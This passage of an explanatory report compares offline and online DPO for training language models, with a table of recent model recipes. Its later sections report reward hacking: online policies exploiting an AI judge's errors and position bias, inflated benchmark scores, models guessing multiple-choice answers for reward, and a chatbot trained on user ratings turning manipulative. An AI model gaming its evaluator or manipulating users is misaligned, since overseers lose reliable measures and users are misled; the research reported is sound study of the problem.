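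Zhou and colleagues put OffSeeker's search costs at zero, but this covers only the training, not the searches that produced the data. At their price of $1 per 1,000 searches, 33,000 records with about 11 tool calls each would cost roughly $370 if every call were a search, which is about the price of the 50-step GRPO run. However, a fixed dataset can be reused in many later experiments, while each online run incurs new search costs.

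### What developers use

Few developers now treat DPO and reinforcement learning as alternatives. Zhao and colleagues describe modern training as a series of stages, in which a model first learns from other models' answers and later improves on its own. Lambert summarizes how four recent families of open models fit DPO into such a series.

| Model | Developer | Use of DPO, according to Lambert |
|---|---|---|
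| SmolLM 3, July 2025 | Hugging Face | On written-out reasoning, after supervised fine-tuning |
| Olmo 3, November 2025 | Allen Institute for AI | On written-out reasoning, after supervised fine-tuning |
| LFM2, November 2025 | Liquid AI | With a correction for length, on semi-online data, before reinforcement learning with checkable answers |
| Nemotron 3, December 2025 | NVIDIA | Together with a related method for single responses, in one offline stage on data scored by a reward model |

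Lambert writes that SmolLM 3 used DPO, though Yang and colleagues identify its method more precisely as anchored preference optimization. Two of the four recipes use parts of RLHF that DPO was supposed to make unnecessary. NVIDIA used a reward model to score the data, and Liquid AI collected some responses from the model as training changed it.

Looking back from 2026, Lambert judges that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one. He thinks it works especially well after a model has learned from many different teachers, as Olmo 3 did, and may help less after a cleaner first stage. He attributes how rarely DPO comes up at the frontier to most large laboratories having enough engineers to use methods that can produce better models. This is one expert's judgment, and he helped build some of the models he describes, but it agrees with the experiments, in which offline DPO gave a real improvement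 and online training usually gave a larger one.

### What online DPO restores and what it brings back

Online DPO restores the feedback that offline training lacks. A response that gains probability as a side effect of training can be sampled, included in a pair, and rejected. In Razin and colleagues' experiment with refusals, for example, a judge that recognized the harmful answers could have marked them as rejected once the model began to write them. Fresh samples also let developers penalize drift in the responses the model currently produces, and HyPO shows that this penalty doesn't require a judge.

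People can rarely label responses as fast as a policy writes them, so a model usually judges them instead, and the policy can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the judge became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the judge's training data. The online policy's true quality eventually fell, as it does with PPO.

In one case they describe, their preference models slightly favored a response because of its position in the pair, even though training had randomized the order. Online training easily exploited this small bias, so the researchers had to show the preference model each pair in both orders and compare the results. An offline policy could not have exploited the bias in this way, since no model judges its responses during training.

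The online policies still reached higher peaks than the offline ones, so in these experiments the benefit of fresh samples outweighed the harm from the judge's errors. But the golden model both labeled the proxy's training data and measured the final quality. If the golden model had a flaw that people would notice, the proxy could learn it, the online policy could exploit it, and the measured quality would go up. The high AlpacaEval 2 scores in Lanchantin and colleagues' study raise a similar doubt, because a reward model guided the training and another language model judged the answers. When GPT-4o replaced the first judge, win rates were lower overall, though the methods ranked in much the same order.

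Sampling from the model during training can become a disadvantage when the judge is worse, as happened with iterative DPO when Zhang and colleagues flipped 45 percent of the labels. Users' own ratings are not a safeguard either. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on such ratings, and it became manipulative.

Automatic checks are harder to exploit, but they only work for tasks with definite answers, and even then models can sometimes exploit them. Lanchantin and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from their mathematics data because a model can earn the reward by picking an option without useful reasoning. They also trained one model on both mathematics, scored by the program, and user requests, scored by the reward model. It did better on user requests than a model trained on those alone. Training on checkable tasks may therefore improve performance on tasks that can't be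 checked automatically, but training on user requests still relied on the reward model's scores to determine which answers counted as good.
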